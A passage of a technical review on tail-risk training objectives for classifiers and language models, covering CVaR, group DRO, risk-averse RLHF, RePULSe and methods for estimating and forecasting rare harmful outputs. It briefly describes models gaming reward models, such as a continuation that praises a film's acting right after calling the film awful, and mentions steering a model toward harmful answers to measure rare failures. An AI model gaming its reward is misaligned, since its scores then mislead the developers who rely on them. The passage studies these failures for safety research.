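JTT still performed well on both Waterbirds and CelebA when tuned on a tenth of the validation data, which is 119 images for Waterbirds. Tuning on a twentieth lowered accuracy on Waterbirds by more than 10 points but did no harm on CelebA, where a twentieth is 993 photographs. The paper's caption wrongly names CelebA as the dataset with the drop.

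The Waterbirds result depends on how Sagawa and colleagues built the validation set. They put half of each kind of bird on each background, so waterbirds on land are far more common in that set than in training. If waterbirds make up the same 23% of both sets, the 119 validation images include about 14 waterbirds on land. A random sample of 119 training images would contain one or two, and a developer would need to sample about 1,200 to get 14.

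Fourteen images are enough to rule out a very bad model but too few to rank good ones. At an accuracy of 85%, the standard error on 14 images is about 9.5 points. A twentieth of the set has about seven waterbirds on land, so each image moves the group's accuracy by 14 points. CelebA's smallest sample would have had only about eight blond men, yet JTT did no worse with it. JTT's score on CelebA was the same at the first three sizes, which suggests that the search kept picking the same model, perhaps because few of the candidates were bad.

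### Choosing by the worst class

A developer without group labels can still use class labels to choose among models by measures other than average accuracy. Yang and colleagues compared rules that use only class labels to decide when to stop training. They measured how much worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with an oracle that stops at the best point for the worst group. The table shows the loss in points for two of their six datasets and the mean over all six.

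| Rule for choosing the stopping point | CelebA | CheXpert | Mean of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on the worst class | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Highest accuracy with classes weighted equally | 4.4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Smallest accuracy gap between classes | 6.1 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Highest AUC | 12.2 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 15.0 |

Choosing models by worst-class accuracy lost 1.8 points on average, while choosing by overall accuracy lost 15.0. Most of the damage in the earlier experiments therefore probably came from using overall accuracy, which a developer can avoid without group labels. When the rule also chose the hyperparameters, Yang and colleagues found that switching from worst-group to worst-class accuracy lost less than 2 points, averaged over all methods.

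That average includes some easy cases. Two of the twelve datasets, ImageNetBG and Living17, list no attributes, so the two rules are presumably identical there. Waterbirds is also easy, because half of the waterbirds in its validation set are on land, and a model that fails on those birds scores badly on the whole class.

### When a class can stand in for a group

The accuracy on a class is a weighted average of the accuracies on its groups:

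$$\text{Acc}(y)=\sum_a P(a\mid y)\,\text{Acc}(y,a).$$

A rare group affects its class's accuracy only in proportion to its share of that class. Blond men are 5.7% of the blond people in CelebA's training data. Suppose model A correctly classifies 90% of blond women and 50% of blond men, while model B correctly classifies 85% and 80%. Accuracy on the blond class is 87.7% for A and 84.7% for B. If blond is the worst class for both models, the worst-class rule selects A, even though A is 30 points less accurate on blond men.

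The actual loss on CelebA was only 5.0 points, probably because a model that answers "blond" more readily does better on both blond men and blond women. Class labels are a good substitute for group labels when performance on the groups within a class rises and falls together, as it seems to on CheXpert.

MultiNLI is a harder case because neutral pairs with a negation word are only 2.9% of the neutral class, so a model can fail on them without lowering the class's accuracy much. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that CVaR DRO's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was 48.2% when they chose the model by worst-class accuracy and 63.0% when they chose it by worst-group accuracy. On CelebA the difference was only 2 points.

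### Choosing when some groups are unknown

Between no group labels and complete ones lies the common situation in which developers know some of the groups that matter and miss others. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that protecting only the known groups can hurt an unknown one. The argument has four steps:

1. Take the model with the lowest average loss. Any model with different group losses must do worse on at least one group, or its average would be lower still.
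2. Take the model with the lowest worst-group loss over all groups. If its group losses differ from those of the average-loss model, there is a group $G$ on which it does worse.
3. Leave $G$ out and minimize the worst loss over the remaining groups. At least one of the best models for this smaller problem is also worse on $G$ than the average-loss model. Otherwise it would have been possible to do better on all the groups at once.
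4. If the average-loss model is already the best for all groups, a similar argument shows that there is a group whose omission either leaves that model optimal or leads to a model that is worse on the omitted group.

The proof places no restriction on the set of models, so it also applies when a developer picks one model from a finite list of trained models. Choosing the model that does best on its worst known group can give a worse result for an unknown group than choosing the model with the lowest average loss. The theorem shows this can happen for some unknown group, not that it happens for every one.

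In a simulation by Gourabathina and colleagues, the omitted group had a spurious correlation opposite to the one in the known groups. Group DRO was 6 to 40 points less accurate on the omitted group than average-loss training. The simulation exaggerates the danger because it gave the omitted group's examples zero weight in group DRO. In practice, a developer who doesn't know about a group would leave its examples mixed in with the other groups, where they would still get some weight.

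Their own method, MARLA, starts from a model trained on average loss and works on a held-out fifth of the training data. It weights each example in proportion to $e^{\gamma(1-p_i)}$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. No example can weigh more than $e^{\gamma}$ times as much as another, which limits the influence of outliers. MARLA then finds the few directions in which the network's features vary most under these weights and learns a correction to the model's outputs using only those directions.

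MARLA depended little on group labels for selection. Switching from worst-class to worst-group selection raised its worst-group accuracy from 90.1% to 90.7% on Waterbirds and from 82.8% to 85.0% on CelebA, and changed it by 1.3 points or less on three other datasets.

To test partial knowledge of the groups, they revealed one attribute of the validation data and measured accuracy on groups that also involved hidden attributes. In the table, the known attribute is race for CheXpert and a single identity for CivilComments, where the test covers all identities.

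| Worst-group accuracy | CheXpert, race known | CivilComments, Black known | CivilComments, LGBTQ known | CivilComments, Muslim known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 41.7 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| CVaR DRO | 37.1 | 57.1 | 55.8 | 56.2 |
| JTT | 58.7 | 57.8 | 57.7 | 57.6 |
| Classifier retraining, class-balanced | 71.1 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 61.5 |
| Group DRO on the known groups | 69.6 | 66.7 | 62.9 | 63.3 |
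| MARLA | 73.4 | 66.1 | 66.8 | 65.2 |

Class-balanced retraining of the last layer beat both CVaR DRO and JTT in every column, although the CheXpert scores for those two methods varied by 15 points or more between runs. On CivilComments, which identity was known made little difference. Models seem to misclassify the toxic comments together whichever identity they mention, as they did in JTT's error set.

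The table cannot show how much the missing labels lowered the scores. Average-loss training scored 63.2% on CivilComments when the researchers chose the model by worst-class accuracy, well above the 48.0% here, so the runs probably differed in more than the labels.

MARLA also led on two sets of hospital records, but those results are weak evidence of robustness. In GRACE, a registry of heart patients, 3.9% of the test patients died in the hospital. A model that predicts survival for everybody would be right 96.1% of the time, while the model trained on average loss was right 95.1% of the time. In MIMIC-IV, 20.0% of the test patients returned within 30 days, and the model trained on average loss had an accuracy of 80.0%, the same as predicting that nobody returns. The groups there are combinations of demographic attributes that don't include the outcome, so a model can have high worst-group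 accuracy and still miss most at-risk patients.

### Using the validation labels for training

Group labels on validation data can also help to train the model. Wang and colleagues save the network at several points in training and refit the last layer of each saved network on the validation data, with all groups weighted equally. They then choose the network with the highest worst-group accuracy after refitting. Accuracy before refitting can be a poor guide to the final model. Two versions of their method were 10 points apart on Waterbirds before refitting and practically equal afterward.

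ProME averaged 87.0% accuracy on the worst group across Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method that used validation labels in the same way. The earlier figures come from other papers with their own training protocols, so the 3-point lead is weak evidence that ProME is better.

Wang and colleagues also use the same labels twice, first to fit each last layer on the full validation set and then to rank the results on that set. The last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 inputs, more than the 1,199 validation images in Waterbirds, so it could fit nearly all of them. The ranking may then favor versions that fit the validation images best. Holding back part of the labeled data for the ranking would avoid this.

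### Spending scarce expert labels

In these studies, a small, well-chosen evaluation set has helped more reliably than a tail objective. All seven methods in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues gained at least 10 points when group labels were used to choose among trained models, whereas JTT clearly beat average-loss training only on CivilComments. Class labels can recover much of that gain, so experts' time is best spent on groups whose failures would not show up in the accuracy of their class.

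Random sampling is a slow way to find rare cases. To collect 100 blond men from CelebA, an expert would have to check about 11,700 random photographs. Among the photographs that JTT's first model got wrong, 9.4% were of blond men, so checking about 1,060 of those would be enough. Used this way, a tail method selects which examples experts review and does not change the training objective.

A sample drawn from a model's mistakes makes the group look harder than it is, because it leaves out the cases the model got right. The bias would be small on CelebA, where the mistakes included 95% of the blond men in the training data, and larger on MultiNLI, where they included only 67% of the worst group. Adding some randomly drawn cases would help measure this bias.

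With 100 examples of a group, a measured accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 3.6 points. That is small enough to detect the gaps of 20 to 40 points that bad selection caused, but too large to settle differences of two or three points between methods. Liu and colleagues note that labeling a validation set also requires the developer to know about the spurious correlations and define the groups accordingly. They leave open whether any method works well without that knowledge.

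## Experiments with tail objectives on language models

The evidence discussed so far comes from classifiers, which pick one answer from a fixed list. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, with some randomness at each step, so the same prompt can lead to a harmless answer on one try and a harmful one on the next. Three papers describe training on the tail in this setting, and they define the tail differently.

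### Fine-tuning by reward

All three build on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to adjust a language model's behavior. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on examples of the kind of text it should write.
2. Show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model gives any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$.
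3. Let the language model write answers, score them, and change its parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

If $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model from step 1, the last step maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

The second term penalizes moving away from the reference model. Without it, the model tends to learn to write odd text that the reward model wrongly scores highly. The three papers change only step 3. In the experiments below, the reward comes from an existing scoring model, such as a toxicity classifier.

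REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm for step 3, has the model write an answer, then raises or lowers that answer's probability in proportion to $r-b$, where $b$ is a typical reward. Training therefore acts directly only on answers the model writes. As bad answers get rarer, they receive fewer direct corrections, though their probability can still fall when training changes similar answers. A classifier doesn't have this problem, because every pass through the data includes its rare training examples.

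### A tail over prompts and a tail over answers

A developer who samples one answer per prompt can train on the lowest-scoring answers in each batch. Some of these will score low because the prompt was hard, and others because the model happened to sample a bad answer. Alternatively, the developer can sample many answers per prompt and train on each prompt's worst answers.

An invented example shows the difference. In it, 90% of the prompts are ordinary and 10% are hostile. Answers to ordinary prompts get a reward of 2, except for one in 100, which gets −5. Every answer to a hostile prompt gets 0. The table shows how the training weight is distributed if the tail is 10%.

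| Kind of answer | Average reward | Tail of the pooled answers | Tail of each prompt's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe failures on ordinary prompts | 0.9% | 9% | 9% |
| Answers to hostile prompts | 10% | 91% | 10% |
| Other answers to ordinary prompts | 89.1% | 0% | 81% |

Both versions give the severe failures ten times their usual weight, but only the pooled tail gives more weight to the hostile prompts. A tail within each prompt leaves every prompt with the same total weight, so if one prompt in 1,000 makes the model fail every time, that prompt still gets a thousandth of the weight. The within-prompt tail can therefore help with rare answers but not with rare kinds of prompt, which correspond to the rare groups in the earlier sections.

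### Risk-averse fine-tuning

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, use the pooled tail. Since a high reward is good, their CVaR is the mean of the lowest rewards, $\mathbb{E}[R\mid R\le q_\alpha]$, where $q_\alpha$ is the reward that a fraction $\alpha$ of answers fall below. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of 128 prompts and let the model write one answer to each.
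2. Score the answers with the reward model.
3. Keep the lowest-scoring answers and discard the rest.
4. Update the model on the answers that remain, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Chaudhary and colleagues found it important for the model to train on successes too, so step 3 keeps the whole batch for the first 30 iterations. The number of answers kept then falls steadily, reaching the target fraction 95% of the way through the run. On the movie-review task, the target is 40% and the run has 194 iterations, so only about the last ten use the full tail objective. This is a mild form of tail training, since the model trains on an average of about 73% of its answers over that run, and about 62% on the task with Wikipedia comments, where the target is 20%.

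In the first task, the model must continue the beginning of a movie review with positive sentiment. In the other two, it must continue the beginning of a Wikipedia comment or of a web text from the RealToxicityPrompts collection without toxicity. The main model was GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and one experiment used GPT-J with 6 billion. Chaudhary and colleagues compared the method with ordinary RLHF and with several other ways of steering a model, such as an instruction in the prompt.

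Their "tail" reward is the average score of the continuations of the most negative or toxic prompts. For movie reviews, these prompts score −2.5 or lower. The cutoff for the two toxicity tasks is +5, which probably includes a large share of the prompts, since GPT-2's own continuations averaged 3.58 over the whole web-text test set. The reward therefore measures average behavior on difficult prompts, not how often the model writes something very bad. Perplexity, the measure of fluency, is lower when the model assigns higher probability to ordinary human text.

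| Task and model | Tail reward, untrained | Tail reward, RLHF | Tail reward, risk-averse | Average reward, RLHF / risk-averse | Perplexity, RLHF / risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, GPT-2 | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 | – | 44.3 / 47.4 |
| Movie reviews, GPT-J | −2.67 | −1.51 | −1.11 | 1.01 / 1.24 | 22.1 / 23.0 |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 | – | – |
| Web text, GPT-2 | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 | 4.29 / 4.58 | 147.3 / 155.2 |

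Risk-averse training had the best tail reward on every task. With three random seeds per method, its lead over RLHF on movie reviews with GPT-2 was only about two standard errors, because both results varied a lot between seeds. On the toxicity tasks, the lead was at least five standard errors. The GPT-J results, and the average rewards and perplexities for web text, come from a single seed.

In the table, the risk-averse model earned a higher average reward than RLHF, by 0.23 with GPT-J and by 0.29 on web text. This is surprising because RLHF trains for average reward, apart from the penalty, and should not have scored lower if both methods had reached their best possible result. The most likely reason is that RLHF had not finished training. Each run made about one pass through the prompts, and answers that already score well may teach the model little, so dropping them could help the model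 learn more from the same amount of training. That would fit the proofs on reweighting, in which weights change the speed of training more than its end point.

The risk-averse model's perplexity was also 4% to 7% higher than RLHF's, which suggests that it had moved further from ordinary text in exchange for more reward. Chaudhary and colleagues saw the same tradeoff on movie reviews, where cutting the tail from 40% to 20% raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. An RLHF run with more iterations or a weaker penalty might have reached the same reward and perplexity. The paper uses one group of RLHF settings for both methods, so it doesn't separate the effect of the tail from the effect of optimizing harder for reward.

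A higher reward also does not always mean better text. In one of the published samples, the prompt is a review that calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and the risk-averse model continues by calling the acting fantastic. The sentiment classifier scores this well, though the result is not a sensible review. The model did not raise its score by simply repeating a word like "great", and its texts were about as long and as varied as those from RLHF. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that they tested text continuation rather than question answering, which is closer to how people use these models now.

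### One model for several risk levels

A risk-averse model is tied to the tail fraction it trained with. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one model that takes the tail fraction as an input, so a developer can choose it after training. They take the tail within each prompt's answers and describe risk-averse fine-tuning as doing the same, but Chaudhary and colleagues' algorithm ranks answers across the batch.

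Their method doesn't sort answers. A small extra network reads the prompt and the tail fraction $\alpha$ and predicts a threshold $\eta$, and each answer with penalized reward $G$ counts as

$$u=\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\max(\eta-G,\,0).$$

This is the threshold form of CVaR from the first section, with the signs reversed because it applies to rewards instead of losses. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the threshold $\eta$ is 1, answers with rewards of 3, 0.5 and −1 count as 1, −1.5 and −9. The model gets no extra credit for an answer above the threshold, and each point below it lowers the counted reward by five. The threshold also moves during training. Each answer above it pushes it up by one unit and each answer below pushes it down by four, so it settles where 20% of the answers are below it.

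During training, Liu, Wu and colleagues draw $\alpha$ from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At each step the model writes 32 answers to each of 8 prompts. To make its behavior depend on $\alpha$, they add five small sets of corrections to the model's attention layers, which control how it combines information from different parts of the text. A small network turns $\alpha$ into five mixing weights that add up to 1. For Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters, this adds about 1% to the parameters and 8% to the training time. Stating the desired risk level in words in the prompt worked less well.

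They prove that a model close to optimal at the five training levels is also close to optimal between them. The extra error is at most $2Lh$, where $h$ is the gap between training levels and $L$ is at least the range of possible rewards divided by the smallest $\alpha$. With $h=0.2$ and a smallest $\alpha$ of 0.1, the bound is at least four times the range of rewards, so the theorem guarantees nothing at the spacing they used. The bound also gets looser as the tail gets smaller.

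The evaluation uses movie reviews, RealToxicityPrompts and Safe-RLHF prompts covering 19 categories of harm. For each test prompt the model writes 64 answers, and the score is the mean over the worst fraction of them. The table gives results for Pythia-70M on the worst 20% and the worst 80% of answers. The harm score is the negative of a cost that a separate model assigns, so higher is better. The sentiment score is the probability that a review is positive, and the toxicity score is the probability that a text is toxic.

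| Measure | Answers scored | Untrained | Risk-averse, trained at 0.1 | Risk-averse, trained at 0.9 | One model for all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score (higher is better) | worst 20% | −2.83 | 8.48 | 5.57 | 8.54 |
| | worst 80% | −2.38 | 9.14 | 8.74 | 9.19 |
| Positive sentiment (higher is better) | worst 20% | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| | worst 80% | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
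| Toxicity (lower is better) | worst 20% | 0.460 | 0.105 | 0.292 | 0.105 |
| | worst 80% | 0.400 | 0.086 | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The paper has no ordinary RLHF baseline. The closest substitute is the risk-averse model trained at 0.9, which drops only the best tenth of the answers. Taken at face value, the comparison strongly favors a small tail, since training at 0.1 instead of 0.9 cut toxicity in the worst fifth of answers from 0.292 to 0.105. The comparison also looks like an outside check on the work of Chaudhary and colleagues, because Liu, Wu and colleagues trained the risk-averse models with that work's official code and default settings.

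However, the published figures have two problems. One is arithmetical. According to the sentiment rows, the worst 13 of 64 answers from the model trained at 0.9 have an average probability of 0.29. Even if each of the next 39 answers had the highest possible score of 1, the average over the worst 52 would be

$$\frac{13\times 0.29+39\times 1}{52}=0.82,$$

and the table has 0.89. The toxicity figures for the same model contain a similar contradiction. The mean over the worst 60% of answers is so far below the mean over the worst 40% that the answers in between would need a negative probability of being toxic.

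The other problem is in the results for larger models. Liu, Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments with Pythia-2.8B, which has 40 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M, and present the results as confirmation. For the risk-averse models, each task has 20 combinations of training level and test level. Pythia-2.8B scored exactly 0.05 higher than Pythia-70M in all 20 on the harm task, 0.01 higher in all 20 on sentiment, and 0.005 higher in all 20 on toxicity. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from a different model family, scored 0.11 above Pythia-70M in 18 of the 20 cases on the harm task and 0.12 above it in the other two. The gaps between separately trained models should not be this uniform, because the harm scores vary by about 0.2 from one random seed to the next.

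These may be mistakes in compiling the tables, and they don't show that the method fails. But the numbers cannot all be what the paper describes, and the three models do not count as three independent results. It would be unwise to rely on them until someone reruns the released code.

With one set of corrections in place of five, the single mixing weight is always 1, so the model can't respond to the risk level. Its harm score on the worst fifth of answers was 7.34, compared with 8.54 for the full version. Liu, Wu and colleagues also had another language model judge the safety of the answers. On the harm task, a risk-averse model trained for the exact level being tested won 52% to 56% of the comparisons against the shared model, so using a single model for all risk levels may be slightly less safe. The judge and the scoring model both measured only safety on that task, so a model that refused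 every request would presumably do well on both.

### A sampler that looks for bad outputs

Neither of these methods solves the problem that training can correct only the answers that the model writes. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out that with billions of queries even a one-in-a-million failure is a large risk. Their method, RePULSe, adds a second language model that writes bad answers so that training can correct them.

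The method starts from a target distribution, which describes the answers that training should see. For a model $p$ it is

$$\sigma(y\mid x)\ \propto\ p(y\mid x)\,e^{-\kappa\, r(x,y)}.$$

An answer is probable under $\sigma$ if its reward is low and the model might plausibly write it. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a reward of −5, the rest have a reward of 5, and $\kappa=1$. The bad answer then has a probability of about 96% under $\sigma$. If it is one answer in a million, its probability under $\sigma$ is about 2%, which is about 22,000 times its probability under the model.

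Nobody can draw from $\sigma$ directly, because that would require a sum over all possible answers. RePULSe approximates it at each training step:

1. The model writes answers, and an ordinary REINFORCE update raises the average reward.
2. The second model, called the proposal, writes its own answers to the same prompts.
3. Each of these answers gets a weight equal to its probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal. The weights are rescaled to add up to 1, which removes the need for the impossible sum.
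4. An additional update lowers the model's probability of writing the weighted answers.
5. The proposal trains to match the target more closely. The target shifts as the model improves, so the proposal has to keep finding whatever bad answers are left.

Zhao and colleagues want the proposal to find many kinds of bad answers, so they train it with an objective that penalizes missing any part of the target.

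They compare RePULSe with four baselines. Two are standard reinforcement learning algorithms that maximize average reward. Another is the same method without the proposal, so that the model itself has to supply the bad answers. The last is REINFORCE with a transformed reward that punishes low scores more heavily. A short calculation shows how closely this last idea is related to RePULSe. An average under $\sigma$ is the same as an average under $p$ with weights $e^{-\kappa r}/Z$, where $Z$ is the mean of $e^{-\kappa r}$ over the model's own answers. If $c$ is the strength of the additional update, the two updates together equal

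$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\Big[\Big(r-b-c\,\frac{e^{-\kappa r}}{Z}\Big)\nabla\log p(y\mid x)\Big],$$

which is ordinary REINFORCE with the reward lowered by $c\,e^{-\kappa r}/Z$. With perfect sampling, then, the objective is a reward transformation and nothing more. Any advantage has to come from the proposal, which finds bad answers that the model would almost never write during training. In the example with one bad answer in 1,000, a step that draws 100 answers from the model has about a 10% chance of including it.

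The proposal requires a second set of answers at every step, which roughly doubles the computation. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave every method the same total number of answers, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the model as the other methods.

A small experiment illustrates the idea. DistilGPT2, a compact version of GPT-2, completes the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens (words or pieces of words). An output is bad if it contains a token from a list made up mostly of swear words. Because the outputs are so short, the total probability of all bad outputs can be computed exactly instead of estimated from samples. Under the standard algorithms, that probability fell quickly at first and then hardly moved. Under RePULSe it kept falling and ended much lower, while the average reward was nearly the same for every method.

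The experiment supports the explanation of why average-reward training stalls. It is a weak guide to practice, because the space of two-token outputs after a single prompt is small enough for a proposal to cover most of it. For their experiments as a whole, Zhao and colleagues report a better tradeoff between average reward and the probability of bad outputs than with the baselines, and more resistance to adversarial attacks.

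The researchers also tried a target that includes only answers with a reward below a fixed threshold, which is the distribution that a CVaR tail describes. They dropped this variant, which did worse in limited tests. They suspect that the threshold gives the proposal no signal when none of its answers fall below it, while the exponential weighting always pulls the proposal toward the lowest rewards it has found. The smaller the tail, the more often a batch would contain no answers below the threshold.

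### Balanced prompts as a baseline

Several of the gains from tail training on classifiers shrank or disappeared when researchers used average-loss training on balanced data as the baseline. The equivalent baseline for language models is ordinary RLHF with more of the difficult prompts, and none of the three papers includes it.

Chaudhary and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of tail selection from the effect of training on more toxic prompts. They built their toxicity training sets with 30% toxic prompts and used the same prompts for the ordinary RLHF run, but they never varied that share. Tail selection also changes the share. If the lowest-scoring answers always came from toxic prompts, the schedule for Wikipedia comments would raise the toxic share from 30% at the start to 100% at the end, averaging about 57% over the run. An ordinary RLHF run on data with 57% toxic prompts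 would test whether choosing answers by their reward helps beyond raising the share of toxic prompts. It needs no new algorithm, only a different sample of the same comments.

Changing the mixture of prompts would not reproduce the method of Liu, Wu and colleagues, because the tail is taken over the answers to each prompt. Their experiments lack two controls, an ordinary RLHF run with the same number of answers per prompt and a run with a transformed reward like the one Zhao and colleagues used. For Zhao and colleagues, the natural control would be to collect bad outputs once, for instance by having people or another model attack the system, and to keep training against that fixed collection. The comparison would show whether the proposal has to keep learning as the model changes.

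The failures in the first two papers were also common. Half of the test prompts in Chaudhary and colleagues' toxicity tasks were toxic, and the untrained Pythia-70M averaged a toxicity of 0.40 over the worst 80% of its answers. The smallest tail that either paper used in training was 10%. Only Zhao and colleagues worked with bad outputs with probabilities close to zero.

Developers who can sort requests into categories can also apply group DRO, treating the categories as groups and using reward in place of loss. The same idea works for training directly on people's preferences between pairs of answers, using each group's loss on its own pairs instead of reward. Group balancing nearly matched group DRO on most of the classifier benchmarks, so a test on language models would need to include both.

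The Safe-RLHF prompts, which cover 19 categories of harm, would suit such a test. Liu, Wu and colleagues used them but report only one overall score. A score of 8.5 could mean that every category scores 8.5, or that 18 score 9 and one scores 0.

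## How rare dangerous behavior differs from a rare subgroup

A waterbird photographed on land and a dangerous answer from a language model are both too rare to affect the average loss much. CVaR depends only on the size of the losses, so the mathematics is the same for both, which is the best reason to expect the classifier results to carry over. But the 56 waterbirds on land are a fixed set of images with correct labels, and the model trains on all of them in every pass through the data. A dangerous answer appears in training only if the model writes it, and then a person or an automated system has to recognize it as dangerous.

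### From one in a hundred to one in a million

In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the smallest non-empty group makes up between 0.2% and 8.6% of the training data, depending on the dataset. The lowest share is in CXRMultisite, a chest X-ray dataset where one group has 574 of the 338,134 training images. On the worst group in that dataset, CVaR DRO scored 50.2%, about the same as average-loss training at 50.1%, while class reweighting reached 61.4%.

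Language models can fail much more rarely than that. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests. When the models always chose the most probable next token, they gave harmful answers to between 0.3% and 16.6% of the requests. When they answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, they gave at least one harmful answer to between 17.9% and 99.5% of the requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure rose from 1.6% to 74.0%. Some of these failures may be errors by the model that judged the answers. If that model wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one false alarm in 10,000 tries.

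The table applies different failure rates to 10,000 answers. The fourth column assumes that every failure scores badly enough to enter the tail.

| Failure rate | Expected failures | Chance of no failure | Failures' share of a 1% tail | Answers needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | under 0.01% | 100% | 300 |
| 1 in 600 (about the rarest benchmark group) | 17 | under 0.01% | 17% | 1,800 |
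| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 1% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.01% | 3,000,000 |

If a model answers 10,000 prompts once each, with a failure rate of one in 10,000 and $\alpha=1\%$, the tail holds 100 prompts, of which on average one gets a dangerous answer. That prompt's weight rises a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%, but the other 99% of the weight goes to prompts that the model merely handles poorly. With $\alpha=0.01\%$, the tail would hold a single prompt, and one wrong score could determine the whole training step. At the batch size of 128 that Chaudhary and colleagues used, only 1.3% of batches would contain a dangerous answer.

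If a model fails at a rate of one in a million, a million samples contain no failure 37% of the time, because $(1-10^{-6})^{10^6}\approx e^{-1}$. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 63%, which Angell and colleagues approximate as 1. If a test of a million answers finds no failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still three in a million. At that rate, a service that answers a billion queries a day would produce 3,000 failures a day.

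The failures behind these overall rates may be concentrated in certain kinds of prompt, which would make the problem easier. If one prompt in 1,000 is of a kind that makes the model fail one time in ten, the overall rate is one in 10,000. A developer who can recognize that kind of prompt can sample more of it and treat it as an ordinary rare group. Angell and colleagues found strong concentration of this sort when they had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to attack the target. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst rewording. The lower figure is too small to check by direct sampling, but for the worst rewordings direct sampling agreed with the estimates. Such a group would be hard to define, however, because the rewordings usually meant the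 same thing as the original.

### Estimating failures too rare to count

Choosing among trained models requires measuring the failure, and the classifier studies did so by counting errors on a few dozen or a few hundred labeled cases. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, a developer would need a million answers to count 100 failures. Angell and colleagues reduce this cost with importance sampling, which draws answers from a second model that fails more often and then corrects for the difference:

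1. Build an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that pushes it toward harmful answers.
2. Draw answers from the unsafe version and let a judge mark the harmful ones.
3. Weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of answers drawn.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer one time in 10,000 and the unsafe version one time in five. If both models give the same harmful answers in the same proportions, each harmful answer gets a weight of 1/2,000. About 100 of 500 answers drawn from the unsafe version are harmful, so the estimate is $100/2{,}000/500=10^{-4}$. Drawing 500 answers from the original model would turn up no harmful ones 95% of the time. The standard error in this ideal case is 9% of the estimate, and direct sampling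 would need about 1.25 million answers to match it. In practice, the number of answers needed fell by a factor of only 10 to 20. One likely reason is that an unsafe model words its harmful answers differently from the original, which makes the weights uneven.

Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities on the order of $10^{-4}$. They checked the method against 10,000 direct samples per request, which at that probability would contain about one harmful answer on average. They also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answer, which removes some of the cases where the two methods might disagree. The evidence is therefore stronger at $10^{-3}$ than at $10^{-4}$, and there is no independent check on estimates as small as the $5\times10^{-12}$ they report for one request. The method also needs access to the model's weights.

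Estimates for each test query don't show how the model will behave on the queries that users send later. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. They define a query's elicitation probability $p$ as the chance that the model's answer shows the behavior, and $Q(n)$ as the value of $p$ that only one query in $n$ exceeds. They convert $p$ to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, and assume that, far enough into the tail, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above a given value falls in a straight line as that value rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

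Under this assumption, $-\log Q(n)$ shrinks by the same factor every time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. Then $-\log_{10} Q(n)$ has fallen from 6 to 4, which is a factor of two thirds. Applying that factor twice more gives 2.67 and 1.78, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. A developer could therefore expect bad answers at deployment even though the test produced none.

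Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on Anthropic models from 2024. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts did, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

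Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful text, which takes little compute but misses other ways of writing the same thing. In a smaller test with repeated sampling, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues always drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. They note that real adversaries may adapt to the model, and the effect of rewording suggests that even innocent changes could matter.

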